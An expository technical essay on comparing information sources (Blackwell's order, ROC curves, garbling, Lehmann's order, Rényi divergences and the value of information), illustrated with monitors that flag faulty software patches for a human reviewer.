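Plans with equal payoffs lie on a straight line with slope (1 − q)r/(q(1 − r)). The best plan is where the highest such line touches the ROC curve. The line joining the points for monitors A and B has a slope of 0.3/0.09, or 10/3. Monitor A is better for people whose slope is below 10/3 and monitor B for those whose slope is above it, except where neither monitor has any value. At a prior of 0.2, the two are equal at a threshold of 5/11, as before. The outage reviewer, whose threshold is 0.8, has a slope of 16. A line this steep separates monitor B's point from every point achievable with monitor A, as the flat surface does in the proof.

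| Threshold r (prior 0.2) | Value of monitor A | Value of monitor C | Value of monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.019 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.112 | 0.090 | 0.078 |
| 0.3 | 0.088 | 0.060 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 |

Monitor C is never worth more than monitor A, whatever the prior, but the choice between monitors A and B depends on the prior. If the agent improves until only 5% of its patches are faulty, monitors A and B are equally valuable at a threshold of about 0.15 instead of 0.45. An alarm from monitor A then raises the probability of a fault only to 0.296. Monitor A is therefore worth nothing to the original reviewer, while monitor B is worth 0.015 per patch, so a reviewer who chose monitor A for the old agent should switch to monitor B.

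### Two kinds of error are enough for two states

Blackwell's 1953 paper showed that when there are two states, all the ways of comparing signals agree and reduce to comparing two kinds of error, here holding a sound patch and shipping a faulty one. The theorem covers decisions with any number of actions, even though an ROC curve describes only choices between two.

As with entropy and the Brier score, the graph of the best payoff in any two-state decision is a weighted sum of simple graphs plus a straight line. Each simple graph has the form max(p − r, 0), with one for each threshold r. The straight line has the same average under every signal, so a signal that is at least as good as another for every threshold is also at least as good for the staged release, the forecaster's report and any other two-state decision. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic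 Curves* (2022) makes the same point in terms of beliefs, stating that the ROC curve is equivalent to the distribution of posteriors that a signal produces when the two states start out equally likely.

Many monitors give a score instead of a yes or no, and the usual way to draw their curve is to lower the alarm cut-off from the highest score to the lowest. This can make a monitor look worse than it is. If the very highest scores mostly go to harmless but unusual patches, holding only those patches is a poor plan. One should first sort the scores by likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a score is for a faulty patch than for a sound one. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) notes that the curve drawn this way lies above the curve from any other ordering, so it is the one to use when comparing monitors.

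Even a poor monitor can be hard to dominate if it outputs a score. Take a measurement that averages 0 in one state and 1 in the other, with normally distributed error. Tamuz points out that no yes-or-no test that is equally reliable in both states, and sometimes wrong, can dominate it, however large the measurement's error is. The measurement very rarely gives an extreme reading that leaves almost no doubt about the state, but the yes-or-no test never does. Only people with extreme thresholds would benefit from such readings, but to dominate in the Blackwell order, a signal must be at least as good for everyone. Two measurements of the same quantity are easier to rank if both have normal errors. The one with the larger error is a garbling of the other, because adding more normal noise to the better measurement reproduces it.

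### What a single summary number can and can't prove

People often summarise an ROC curve by the area under it, or AUC, which is 0.5 for a useless monitor and 1 for a perfect one. When a monitor gives only two results, the AUC is (1 + d)/2, where d is the difference between its two alarm rates. The AUC is 0.85 for monitor A, 0.78 for monitor C and 0.745 for monitor B.

Monitor C therefore has a larger area under its curve than monitor B. But monitor B is worth more to the original reviewer (0.068 against 0.060) and to the outage reviewer, for whom monitor C is worth nothing. At a prior of 0.2, monitor C is better only for thresholds below 0.26. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) explains that the area is an average of true-positive rates that weights every false-positive rate equally, and that this weighting has little to do with anyone's payoffs. It concludes that when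 two curves cross, we can't say in general which classifier is better, and that the tangent to the curve is what matters.

A summary number can still rule out dominance. If one signal dominates another, it has at least as large an area, at least as much mutual information and at least as high an expected score under any proper scoring rule. So if any of these measures is higher for monitor A, monitor B can't dominate it, and if another is higher for monitor B, neither dominates. Monitor A has more mutual information at a prior of 0.2, but monitor B brings a larger gain in accuracy, so the two are unranked. Agreement among a few measures doesn't prove that one signal dominates, because the ranking could still reverse at a threshold that has little weight in any of them.

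### Checking for a garbling when there are many states

With three or more states, there is no single curve to draw, and Blackwell, in his 1953 paper, treats comparisons limited to decisions with a fixed number of actions as weaker than the full order. The garbling condition is easier to check. Its unknowns are the probabilities M(y|x), which must be non-negative, add up to 1 for each x, and turn σ into σ′ in every state. These requirements are linear, so a computer can look for a solution by linear programming, which Rauh and colleagues describe as computationally easy.

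QuantEcon has a similar program, which searches for the garbling matrix that brings one signal as close as possible to another. In its example, the first signal has three possible observations, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. The second signal is right 75% of the time. The program garbles the first signal into the second with an error of about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The smallest error it can reach in garbling the second into the first is 0.144, so no garbling of the second signal reproduces the first.

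If the linear program has no solution, the signal is not a garbling of the other, but this result doesn't show how far it is from being one, as Rauh and colleagues point out. Most solvers can, however, also return a proof that no solution exists. The proof is a set of multipliers that one can read as the payoff table of a decision in which the supposedly worse signal does better. An engineer can then ask whether anyone actually faces a decision like that.

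*Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) gives a simple formula for testing dominance when the supposedly better signal has as many observations as there are states, none of them redundant. The equations for M then have only one solution, and the formula checks whether any of its entries is negative. With three states, the signal's three posteriors are the corners of a triangle, and it dominates another signal if and only if all of the other signal's posteriors lie inside that triangle. Liu verified the result in Lean.

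Liu applies the idea to monitors that try to name the type of failure. Suppose a patch can be sound, crash the program or leak data. The monitor names the failure correctly on 60% of bad patches. On the rest, and on all sound patches, it gives a random report, with an 80% chance of "fine", 10% of "crash" and 10% of "leak". The alternative is a plain alarm that goes off on 60% of bad patches of either type and on 10% of sound ones.

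Neither the plain alarm nor the monitor that names failures is better for every decision, so the two are unranked. Reproducing the plain alarm from the other monitor's reports would require sounding it with probability 0.93 after "crash" or "leak" and −0.11 after "fine", which is impossible because a probability cannot be negative. If crashes and leaks each make up 10% of patches, the plain alarm is worth 0.060 to the original reviewer, who treats both types of failure alike, and the other monitor is worth 0.047. A team that has to decide which specialist to call would instead want the names.

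### More mutual information at every prior

Higher mutual information at one prior doesn't establish dominance, as monitors A and B show. Information theorists call one signal "more capable" than another if it has more mutual information at every prior. A signal that dominates another is always more capable, because adding noise can't increase mutual information. But a more capable signal doesn't always dominate, as Rauh and colleagues stress and information theorists have known since the 1970s.

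For example, one test gives a correct verdict on 60% of patches and returns "unclear" on the other 40%, whether or not they are faulty. A second test always gives a verdict and is right 90% of the time for both faulty and sound patches. The first test has more mutual information at every prior. At the reviewer's prior of 0.2, it provides 0.433 bits and the second provides 0.358. But the first is worth only 0.084 to the reviewer, while the second is worth 0.102. The reviewer doesn't need certainty to hold a patch, so the first test's extra certainty doesn't make up for its unclear results.

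Rauh and colleagues add an example in which the trouble comes from merging states. It is easiest to follow as a story about patches. Of all patches, 3/8 are sound but affect a feature that nobody uses, 3/8 are sound and affect a live feature, and 1/4 are faulty. Shipping a sound patch to a live feature pays 1, holding a faulty patch pays 1, and everything else pays 0. Two monitors are on offer, and both alarm on every faulty patch:

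| Share of patches that set off an alarm | Unused feature, sound | Live feature, sound | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even monitor | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Lopsided monitor | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

If an engineer treats the two kinds of sound patch as one, the monitors look identical, since each alarms on a third of all sound patches and on every faulty one. Someone whose payoffs depended only on whether a patch was faulty would have no reason to prefer either. But with the payoffs above, following the even monitor gives an expected payoff of 1/2, while following the lopsided one gives 3/8, because all of its false alarms fall on the patches where a delay matters. Shipping every patch without a monitor also gives 3/8, so the lopsided monitor adds no value with these payoffs.

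The lopsided monitor nevertheless has more than twice as much mutual information with the three states, 0.66 bits compared with 0.31. Most of the extra information is about whether anyone uses the feature, which doesn't matter for the decision. Rauh and colleagues found the relation between the two monitors striking. If each sound patch is replaced with another sound patch chosen at random before the lopsided monitor checks it, the result is the even monitor. The replacement adds noise before the observation. The theorem covers only noise added afterwards, so it doesn't rule out that this noise helps.

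The lopsided monitor has more mutual information at the frequencies given here, but the even monitor would have more if patches for unused features were very rare. Rauh and colleagues therefore go too far in presenting the lopsided monitor as more capable. Their example still shows that two monitors with the same error rates on merged states can differ in value, and that the one with more information about the full states can be less valuable.

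The list of states should separate any two states in which an action has different payoffs. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) compares ROC curves for two hypotheses that each cover many states. For the same reason, its result that the higher curve is better for any losses from false positives and false negatives is restricted to payoffs that depend only on which hypothesis is true.

### Testing for dominance in people's judgments

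The theorem can also help show whether people have learned anything. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked 300 novices to judge the probability that a pictured white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. The novices first made 100 judgments and saw the right answer after each. They then made another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they took a test with neither feedback nor AI.

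The AI was about 94% accurate, and the researchers showed its output in three ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another group saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0 or 1. The rest saw only "blast" or "non-blast". Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities came closer to the actual frequencies.

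People might have achieved this improvement either by learning which cells were hard to classify and becoming less certain about those, or by toning down all their answers by the same rule. Only the first would give a decision-maker more information, because the second relabels the judgments without helping anyone tell a blast from a non-blast.

To separate the two, Hegeman and colleagues replaced each stated probability with the frequency it stood for. If a person says 80% about cells that turn out to be blasts 60% of the time, a doctor should read that person's 80% as 60%. They estimated this correction for every participant, before and after the AI, using a model in which the log-odds of a blast are a linear function of the log-odds the person states. The correction cancels any toning down that is linear in log-odds, so any remaining gain would have to come from participants getting better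 at telling blasts from other cells.

They then checked whether the corrected judgments after the AI were a mean-preserving spread of those before it. For two states, there is a graphical test. Let F(p) be the share of judgments at or below p, and plot the area under F from 0 up to each threshold t. One set of judgments dominates another if its curve is at least as high everywhere and the two curves meet at t = 1. The area has a direct meaning, because

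$$\int_0^t F(p)\,dp = E[\max(t-p,\,0)].$$

This is the expected payoff for a reviewer with threshold t, if holding gives a payoff of zero and shipping gives t − p. The test therefore compares the value of the judgments at every threshold.

The later judgments barely passed. Their curve was slightly higher than the earlier one in all three groups, with no obvious difference between the groups, and the AI's own curve was far above both. The group that saw only "blast" or "non-blast" was not told which cells were uncertain, yet it gained about as much as the others. Hegeman and colleagues conclude that the cautious display taught people how certain to be in general, but not which cells they should be more certain about.

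The dominance result is weak evidence of any gain. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they compared the curves by eye, without a statistical test. A gap this small could easily come from sampling error or from the fitted correction. The comparison between groups is more convincing, because separate measures of accuracy and discrimination also showed no clear advantage for the group that saw the cautious probabilities.

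Comparing whole distributions still shows differences that are missed by "resolution", the variance of the corrected judgments, which psychologists often use to measure discrimination. Hegeman and colleagues describe two perfectly calibrated systems that both have a resolution of 1/12. The first is certain about a third of the images, half of which are blasts, and gives a probability of 50% for the rest. The second always gives either 21% or 79%. For a doctor who treats when the probability is above 1/4, the first system has the higher expected payoff, 0.292 against 0.269. With a threshold of 1/2, the second is better, by 0.144 to 0.083.

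## Ranking signals that Blackwell's order leaves unranked

Blackwell's order ranks two signals only if every possible user would agree on the ranking, so it leaves most pairs unranked, including monitors A and B. To rank more pairs, one has to drop some decision problems, settle for less than full dominance, assume many observations instead of one, or accept a ranking that suits only some users.

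### When worse states call for stronger actions

Suppose a patch can be sound, have a minor fault or have a severe one. Monitor D alarms on 10% of sound patches, 40% of those with minor faults and 80% of those with severe faults. Monitor E is the same except that it alarms on 20% of sound patches. Monitor E is not a garbling of monitor D, even though D looks plainly better. Turning D's signal into E's would require noise that adds alarms on sound patches but not on faulty ones, and the noise in a garbling can't depend on the patch's state.

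Blackwell's theorem therefore implies that some decision favours monitor E, but that decision is an odd one. Suppose the three kinds of patch are equally common, and some action gains 1 on a sound patch, loses 3 on a minor fault and gains 2 on a severe one, compared with doing nothing. Taking this action after each alarm is worth 0.2 with monitor E and 0.167 with monitor D, because monitor E's extra alarms all fall on sound patches, where the action gains 1.

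In 1988 the statistician Erich Lehmann proposed an order that compares signals only on monotone problems. In these problems, states and actions both run from low to high, and a higher action that beats a lower one in some state also beats it in every higher state. The signals must satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property, meaning that higher observations are relatively more likely in higher states.

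Kim (2023), in *Comparing information in general monotone decision problems*, explains Lehmann's order in terms of noise. The noise may depend on the state, provided it tends to push observations up in low states and down in high ones, so that it can only weaken the link between observations and the state. Changing a ninth of monitor D's quiet results on sound patches to alarms produces monitor E, so D is at least as good as E in every monotone problem. Kim also extends the comparison to actions with several dimensions, such as a seller's menu of prices and quantities.

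Lehmann's order is easy to test. Kim credits Ian Jewitt with showing that, under the likelihood condition, one signal ranks above another in Lehmann's order exactly when it does so in Blackwell's order for every pair of states taken alone. A problem with three states therefore requires three comparisons of ROC curves. With only two states, the test is the same as Blackwell's, so monitors A and B stay unranked.

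Lehmann's order applies only to states that have a natural order, which crashes and data leaks lack. The likelihood condition is also demanding. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) drops this condition and compares signals by how widely they spread the average of the state. When the condition holds, the ranking is the same as Lehmann's. When it doesn't, the higher-ranked signal is still guaranteed to have a higher value in monotone problems with two actions.

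### Two actions and any number of states

Chen also proposes an order, called linear-Blackwell, for states with no natural ranking. One signal ranks above another if it is at least as valuable in every problem with two actions. To test this, one merges the states into two groups, using weights, and compares the signals' ROC curves for those groups. The first signal must pass for every grouping and every set of weights.

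Suppose one of three files is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. A naming test identifies the faulty file 60% of the time and otherwise reports nothing. A clearing test always rules out one of the two fault-free files, chosen at random. The naming test is at least as valuable as the clearing test for every choice between two actions. For example, if rewriting the first file gains 2 when it is faulty and loses 1 when it is not, the naming test is worth 0.4 and the clearing test 0.333.

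With three actions this can change. A team that has to release one of the files and wants a sound one always succeeds with the clearing test. With the naming test, it is certain to succeed in 60% of cases and has a two-thirds chance in the rest, so it succeeds 86.7% of the time overall. Neither test is therefore a garbling of the other.

Chen's order extends to problems with more than two actions if the actions can be arranged so that, at every belief, the expected payoff rises to a single peak and then falls. The staged release meets this condition, but the choice among three files doesn't. The order also applies to contracts in which an employer pays a worker according to a signal about what the worker did. Chen shows that a signal ranks higher exactly when the employer can bring about any behaviour possible with the other signal, at no higher expected pay.

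### A guaranteed share of the value

Another approach is to weaken Blackwell's condition but still apply it to every decision problem. In *Weighted Garbling*, Kim and Obara (2026) ask whether one signal is always worth at least some fixed share of another's value.

The discussion of mutual information compared two tests. The careful test is right on 60% of patches and returns "unclear" on the rest, while the quick test is right on 90%. The original reviewer gains less from the careful test than from the quick one, but the careful test is worth at least three-quarters as much as the quick test in every decision problem.

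A reviewer with the careful test can pick 37.5% of the unclear results at random and toss a coin to turn each into a verdict. The reviewer then has verdicts on 75% of all patches, with 60% certainly right and 15% right half the time. Their accuracy is 67.5/75, or 90%, the same as the quick test's. On the remaining patches the reviewer can take the default action and do no worse than with no test. The careful test is therefore worth at least 75% of what the quick test is worth. This minimum cannot be raised, because when the decision is a guess between two equally likely states, the careful test adds 0.3 to the chance of being right and the quick test adds 0.4.

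Kim and Obara call this relation weighted garbling, because it multiplies each observation's probability by a weight that is the same in every state before adding noise. For signals with finitely many observations, a positive share exists exactly when every posterior from one signal is an average of posteriors from the other. With two states, this only requires that the other signal's most extreme posteriors lie at or beyond those of the first. A linear program then gives the size of the share, which doesn't depend on the prior.

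Neither monitor passes this test against the other, because A has the lower posterior after a quiet result and B has the higher posterior after an alarm. So neither is guaranteed to provide any share of the other's value.

The guaranteed share can be too small to matter. A test that revealed the state on one patch in a thousand and otherwise reported nothing would rank at least as high as any other test, but its guaranteed share could be as low as 0.1%. Such a test is still useful to someone who can wait, though a reviewer who must decide about every patch cannot. Kim and Obara consider a decision-maker who faces a changing state, observes the same signal in every period and acts only once, like an employer seeing a long line of applicants. If waiting has no penalty, the deadline is far enough away and the starting belief is not too extreme, the signal with the wider range of posteriors is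 at least as good in every such problem. The converse also holds, barring ties at the edge of the range.

### Many independent runs

Many observations from one signal can dominate equally many from another even when a single observation doesn't, which answers a question Blackwell asked in 1951. Suppose a reviewer can run either the careful test or the quick test several times on a patch, with independent errors. The table shows how often the reviewer's best guess is wrong when the two states are equally likely.

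| Runs | Careful test | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Because the careful test either reveals the state or reports nothing, it dominates exactly when its error in this one decision is no higher. It dominates with two runs, does not with three, and dominates again with four or more.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, found the general condition for two states. It uses the Rényi divergences, a family of measures with one member for each positive number t:

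$$R_t = \frac{1}{t-1}\,\ln \sum_x \sigma(x\mid s)^t\,\sigma(x\mid s')^{1-t}.$$

Here s is one state and s′ the other. As t approaches 1, the formula approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and as t grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. If the most extreme likelihood ratios are finite and differ between the two signals, then one signal dominates the other for every large enough number of runs exactly when all of its Rényi divergences are higher, whichever state is taken first.

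The condition is necessary because each divergence increases with the expected payoff in one particular decision problem, and n independent runs multiply the divergence by n. If one signal has a lower divergence than another after one run, it therefore still has a lower divergence when both are run n times, and so a lower expected payoff in that problem. The proof that the condition is sufficient is harder and uses the theory of large deviations, which gives the probabilities of very unlikely samples.

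Monitors A and B fail this test too. With monitor B, an alarm is 50 times as likely on a faulty patch as on a sound one, compared with 8 times for monitor A. But a quiet result is 4.5 times as likely on a sound patch as on a faulty one with monitor A, compared with about twice for monitor B. Because each monitor gives stronger evidence in one direction, no equal number of runs can rank them. Unequal numbers can, and Mu and colleagues show that the smallest ratio between the two signals' divergences gives the exchange rate between their runs. With many runs, monitor A needs about 1.9 times as many as monitor B to dominate it, and monitor B needs about 2.2 times as many to dominate monitor A.

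Mu and colleagues contrast their order with an older one from Moscarini and Smith (2002), in which the number of runs needed may depend on the decision. The older order ranks nearly every pair. It ranks monitor A above monitor B because, after many runs, each additional run multiplies the error of the best guess by about 0.71 with monitor A and 0.76 with monitor B. The outage reviewer, whose threshold is 0.8, gains nothing from one run of monitor A, but two runs are worth 0.0192, compared with 0.0173 for two runs of monitor B.

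All of this assumes that errors are independent, which is more realistic for a vaccine trial with many patients than for a monitor that rereads the same patch and is likely to repeat its mistakes.

### Three states, and a conjecture that failed

Mu and colleagues extended their conditions to more than two states, proved them necessary and conjectured that they were also sufficient. Liu disproved the conjecture in September 2026 with two signals, P and Q, that each have two possible observations. The table gives the probability of the first observation.

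| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal P | 1/2 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Signal Q | 1/2 | 2/5 | 11/15 |

A single draw of P doesn't dominate a single draw of Q, even though P is much better at separating state 1 from state 2 and the pair meets all the conditions in the conjecture. Suppose the three states are equally likely. Both of P's observations leave the probability of state 0 at exactly 1/3, since 1/2 is a third of 1/2 + 1/5 + 4/5. Signal Q moves it to 0.306 or 0.366. A bet that gains 2/3 in state 0 and loses 1/3 otherwise breaks even when that probability is 1/3, so P is worth nothing to someone deciding whether to take the bet, while Q is worth 0.015.

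However large n is, n draws from P cannot be garbled into n draws from Q. Each observation has two ratios, its probabilities in states 1 and 2 divided by its probability in state 0. The product of these ratios is 16/25 for both of P's observations and for Q's second one. After n draws, every result from P therefore lies on the curve where the product is (16/25)ⁿ, and so does the result in which Q gives its second observation every time. Garbling averages the ratios of the results it combines, and because the curve is strictly convex, an average of different points on it never lies on it. A garbling could therefore produce that result of Q only from results of P with exactly the same two ratios. P has no such results, because Q's ratio for state 1 is 6ⁿ/5ⁿ, while P's ratios are all powers of 2 divided by 5ⁿ, and 6ⁿ is divisible by 3. Liu checked the counterexample in Lean.

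The counterexample works only because of a tie. Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix majorization in large samples*, had already proved a slightly different version of the conjecture for any number of states. Their version also requires strict inequalities in certain limiting cases, and P and Q tie in one of them. Reversing Q's observation at random even once in a thousand draws would break the tie, and P would then dominate Q in large samples by their theorem.

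*All you need is log* (Balsubramani, 2026) gives a different three-state counterexample with the same kind of tie. Two draws from one signal dominate two from the other, but dominance fails for every odd number of draws. Liu's pair also rules out a weaker conjecture that this example leaves open, that the conditions guarantee dominance for at least some number of draws.

### When people have other sources

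A reviewer seldom relies on one monitor alone, and other information can change how two signals rank. Mu and colleagues prove that, for two states and barring ties, there is an independent source that makes the first signal dominate the second when combined with each, if and only if the first signal's Rényi divergences are all higher.

The careful and quick tests show how this can happen. Suppose a colleague tosses a coin, runs the careful test after heads and the quick test after tails, and tells the reviewer which test it was and the result. If the reviewer adds a careful test, they have two careful results after heads and one of each after tails. If the reviewer adds a quick test, they have one of each after heads and two quick results after tails. Both additions give one of each half the time. The other half, the careful test gives two careful results and the quick test gives two quick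 ones, and two careful results dominate two quick ones. The careful test is therefore the better addition in every decision problem, although neither test dominates the other on its own.

If one signal dominates another, adding an independent source cannot reverse the ranking, but adding a related source can. For example, an encrypted copy of a perfect test's result is worth nothing by itself, so every monitor dominates it. But to a reviewer who also has the key, the encrypted copy is worth more than any imperfect monitor. No added source can reverse the ranking when the better signal includes the other, as a monitor's full log includes its alarm, because someone with the log can do whatever they could have done with the alarm alone.

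### A single number

A single number can rank every pair of signals, but the ranking depends on whose interests are counted. *A Normalized Value for Information Purchases* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2017) considers investors who dislike risk and can place any bet with zero expected profit under their prior beliefs, so only new information gives them a reason to bet. Some of these investors have the same risk aversion at every level of wealth. A signal's index at a given price is the risk aversion at which such an investor would be indifferent between buying it and not. The index doubles if the price halves. Investors whose risk aversion is below the index at every level of wealth buy the signal, and those whose risk aversion is always above it don't.

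For two states, a prior q and a price c, solving the investor's problem gives

$$\text{index} = -\frac{1}{c}\,\ln\sum_x \sigma(x\mid \text{faulty})^{q}\,\sigma(x\mid\text{sound})^{1-q}.$$

At a given price, this quantity is proportional to the Rényi divergence with t = q, so it adds up over independent runs. At a prior of 0.2 and a price of 1, it is 0.201 for monitor A and 0.122 for monitor B. Monitor B has the higher value if more than about 82% of patches are faulty.

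The index never contradicts Blackwell's order, but it reflects a very specific investment decision. It is infinite for any signal that always rules out some state, because the investor can then bet without limit against that state. The clearing test for the three files therefore scores as high as perfect information. The naming test scores only 0.92 at a price of 1, even though it is at least as good as the clearing test for every choice between two actions. An earlier index, published by Cabrales and colleagues in 2013, is the average fall in entropy and applies to investors who have equal wealth and never risk ruin.

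Before using any such number, one should check that it never rises when a signal gets worse. Comparing every ranked pair would be impossible, but Cheng and Kim (2026), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, show that for smooth measures it is enough to check small changes to each signal. For Blackwell's order, each change replaces one observation with another, with the same small probability in every state. A smooth measure respects the whole order if no such replacement raises it and if relabelling an observation or splitting one into two copies leaves the measure unchanged.

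The same small change can show that a measure is bad. Suppose someone rates monitors by how often they change the reviewer's action. Randomly turning a few of monitor A's quiet results into alarms would make the monitor worse but raise its rating above 24%, because the reviewer would still hold after every alarm.

For Lehmann's order, Cheng and Kim make the replacements only in low states or only in high ones. Fewer measures are consistent with this order than with Blackwell's. The average fall in entropy is consistent with both, and with equal priors it is 0.27 bits for monitor D and 0.19 bits for monitor E. The value of a signal in the unusual decision where monitor E was worth more is consistent with Blackwell's order but not Lehmann's.

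Passing these tests doesn't make a measure a good guide to pairs that Blackwell's order leaves unranked, since mutual information and accuracy rank monitors A and B differently.

### Choosing between monitors A and B with a rough threshold

None of these orders determines which monitor the reviewer should buy for a single run on each patch. The two monitors' values cross at a threshold of 5/11, so the reviewer only needs to know which side of 5/11 the threshold lies on.

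If the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 and the stakes add up to 1, monitor A is worth 0.16 − 0.24r and monitor B is worth 0.1 − 0.108r across that range.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Value at r = 0.3 | 0.088 | 0.068 |
| Value at r = 0.6 | 0.016 | 0.035 |
| Average value, all thresholds equally likely | 0.0520 | 0.0514 |
| Largest loss from having chosen the wrong monitor | 0.019 | 0.020 |
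| Smallest share of the other monitor's value | 45% | 77% |

Monitor A does very slightly better on the average payoff and the largest loss, but monitor B guarantees a much larger share of A's value than A does of B's. A reviewer who cares about the average payoff should treat the two as equal and buy the cheaper one.

That near-tie depends on stakes that always add up to 1. In practice the reviewer is usually unsure about one of the payoffs, and which monitor is better can depend on which payoff that is. Suppose the loss from delaying a sound patch is 0.3, but the gain from holding a faulty one could be anything from 0.2 to 0.7. The threshold again lies between 0.3 and 0.6, but it is high only when little is at stake. If every gain in that range is equally likely, monitor A is ahead by an average of 0.0054 per patch. Suppose instead that the gain is 0.7 and the loss could be anything from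 0.3 to 1.05. The thresholds cover the same range, but the stakes are now largest at high thresholds, where monitor B is better, and it comes out ahead by 0.0066.

The reviewer could also learn more about the payoffs before buying a monitor. In the case where the stakes add up to 1, learning the exact threshold first would be worth 0.0047 per patch on average, about 9% of either monitor's value. Over ten thousand patches that adds up to 47, the same as the gain from stopping 67 faulty patches at the original stakes.

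## How value depends on strength, on other signals and on the options available

Monitors A and B had fixed error rates. A monitor's value changes when a team makes it more accurate, runs a second one beside it or gives the reviewer more actions to choose from.

### Weak monitors

Take a monitor that is right with the same probability a on faulty and sound patches. At a = 0.5 its reports are coin tosses. At higher accuracy, an alarm is a/(1 − a) times as likely on a faulty patch as on a sound one. This ratio has to exceed 12/7 to make the reviewer hold the patch, as with any alarm, so a has to be above 12/19, or 63.2%. Below that accuracy the reviewer ships every patch and the monitor is worth nothing. Above it, the reviewer holds a share a of the faulty patches and 1 − a of the sound ones, so the monitor's value is

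$$0.7\times 0.2a-0.3\times 0.8(1-a)=0.38a-0.24.$$

Raising the monitor's accuracy from 50% to 63% therefore gains nothing, and each later percentage point gains 0.0038. If every point above 50% had the same price, the reviewer should buy a perfect monitor at any price below 0.0028 per point and no monitor at any higher price. In practice the last few points usually cost more than the first, so the reviewer might stop short of 100%, but a small improvement over 50% would never be worth buying.

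The value here is convex in accuracy because its slope never falls. Bagh and Kusunose (2019), in *On the Economic Value of Signals*, give general conditions under which a signal's value is convex in the input used to produce the signal, in some cases over the whole range.

### Radner and Stiglitz's theorem

A signal's value can rise slowly at first as its accuracy improves, even when every report changes the action. In the staged release, where the reviewer picks the share of users who get the patch, raising accuracy from 50% to 55% adds 0.0010 to the value, and raising it from 55% to 60% adds another 0.0031.

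The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that a wide class of signals starts this way. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem and extend it. Let θ measure the strength of a signal, with θ = 0 for one that reveals nothing, and suppose there are finitely many states and observations. The theorem has two conditions:

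- The person has a best plan that takes the same action a₀ after every observation when θ = 0, and the planned actions approach a₀ as θ falls to zero.
- The probability of each observation in each state has a derivative with respect to θ at θ = 0.

If both hold, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. A signal that is worth something at a higher strength must then have increasing returns over some range below that strength.

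The reasoning is short if the actions also change smoothly. A small rise in θ changes the person's actions and the probabilities of the observations. Small changes of action make no first-order difference, because a₀ is already the best choice. The change in the probabilities contributes

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(a_0,s)\sum_x \frac{d\sigma(x\mid s)}{d\theta},$$

which is zero, because the probabilities of all the observations in a state always add up to 1.

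Either condition can fail. A reviewer with a prior of 0.3 has no single best action, and the monitor is then worth 0.42(a − 0.5), so even the first percentage point above a = 0.5 adds 0.0042. The other condition fails for a monitor that alarms on a share θ of faulty patches and never on a sound one. This monitor is worth 0.14θ to the original reviewer, so its value rises as soon as θ exceeds zero. The reviewer holds the patch after every alarm, however rare alarms are, so the action planned after an alarm does not approach shipping as θ falls.

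The second condition fails when θ is the number of independent measurements with normal errors. The average of n measurements separates two states in proportion to the square root of n, which rises infinitely steeply at zero. The theorem does apply to a firm that learns about demand by moving its price away from a level at which sales carry no information about it, because the separation is then proportional to the price change. Chade and Schlee think the square-root form suits a consumer learning about a product's quality, but they admit that economists know very little about which form to choose. Even when θ is the number of measurements, returns don't always diminish. Chade and Schlee construct a decision with unbounded payoffs in which the value of information rises ever faster with the sample size.

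The flat start depends on the units, because relabelling θ can make the curve rise steeply at zero. Chade and Schlee answer that the problem returns once the person has to pay. If a small purchase leaves someone worse off than buying nothing, and a large one leaves them better off, this stays true under any relabelling that keeps the amounts in order.

### When the first unit is worth something

The theorem's first condition mixes properties of the decision with properties of the signal. De Lara and Gossner separate them, distinguishing people for whom one action is clearly best, people who are indifferent between actions, and people whose best action changes smoothly with their belief.

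The value of weak news can be zero, proportional to the news's strength, or proportional to the square of its strength, and an insurance example shows all three cases. A property owner can insure against a total loss, and the premium includes a fixed fee. Below some probability of loss, the owner buys no insurance. Exactly at that probability, the owner is indifferent between no cover and a substantial amount, and above it the amount of cover rises smoothly. Suppose some news will move the probability up or down by a small ε, with equal chances. The news is worth nothing to an owner well below the cut-off. For an owner exactly at the cut-off, its value is proportional to ε. An insured owner above the cut-off adjusts the cover by an amount of order ε and gains an amount of order ε².

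The value of the first unit then depends on how fast the belief changes as information starts to arrive. In the table, "finite" means positive and finite.

| How information arrives | One action clearly best | Actions tied | Action changes smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a continuous noisy reading for a time θ | Zero | Infinite | Finite |
| Watching for occasional events for a time θ | Finite if one event changes the action, otherwise zero | Finite | Finite |
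| Belief moves up or down by θ, with equal chances | Zero | Finite | Zero |

The continuous reading moves the belief by an average distance of about √θ. When θ is small, √θ is far larger than θ, which is why the start of the reading is so valuable to someone who is undecided.

The row for occasional events matters most for the reviewer, who could run a patch in a test environment and watch for crashes. If crashes are more than 12/7 times as frequent with faulty patches as with sound ones, a single crash is enough to make the reviewer hold the patch, so even the first minute of testing has some value. If the ratio is lower, a short test is worth almost nothing, because only two or more crashes could change the decision.

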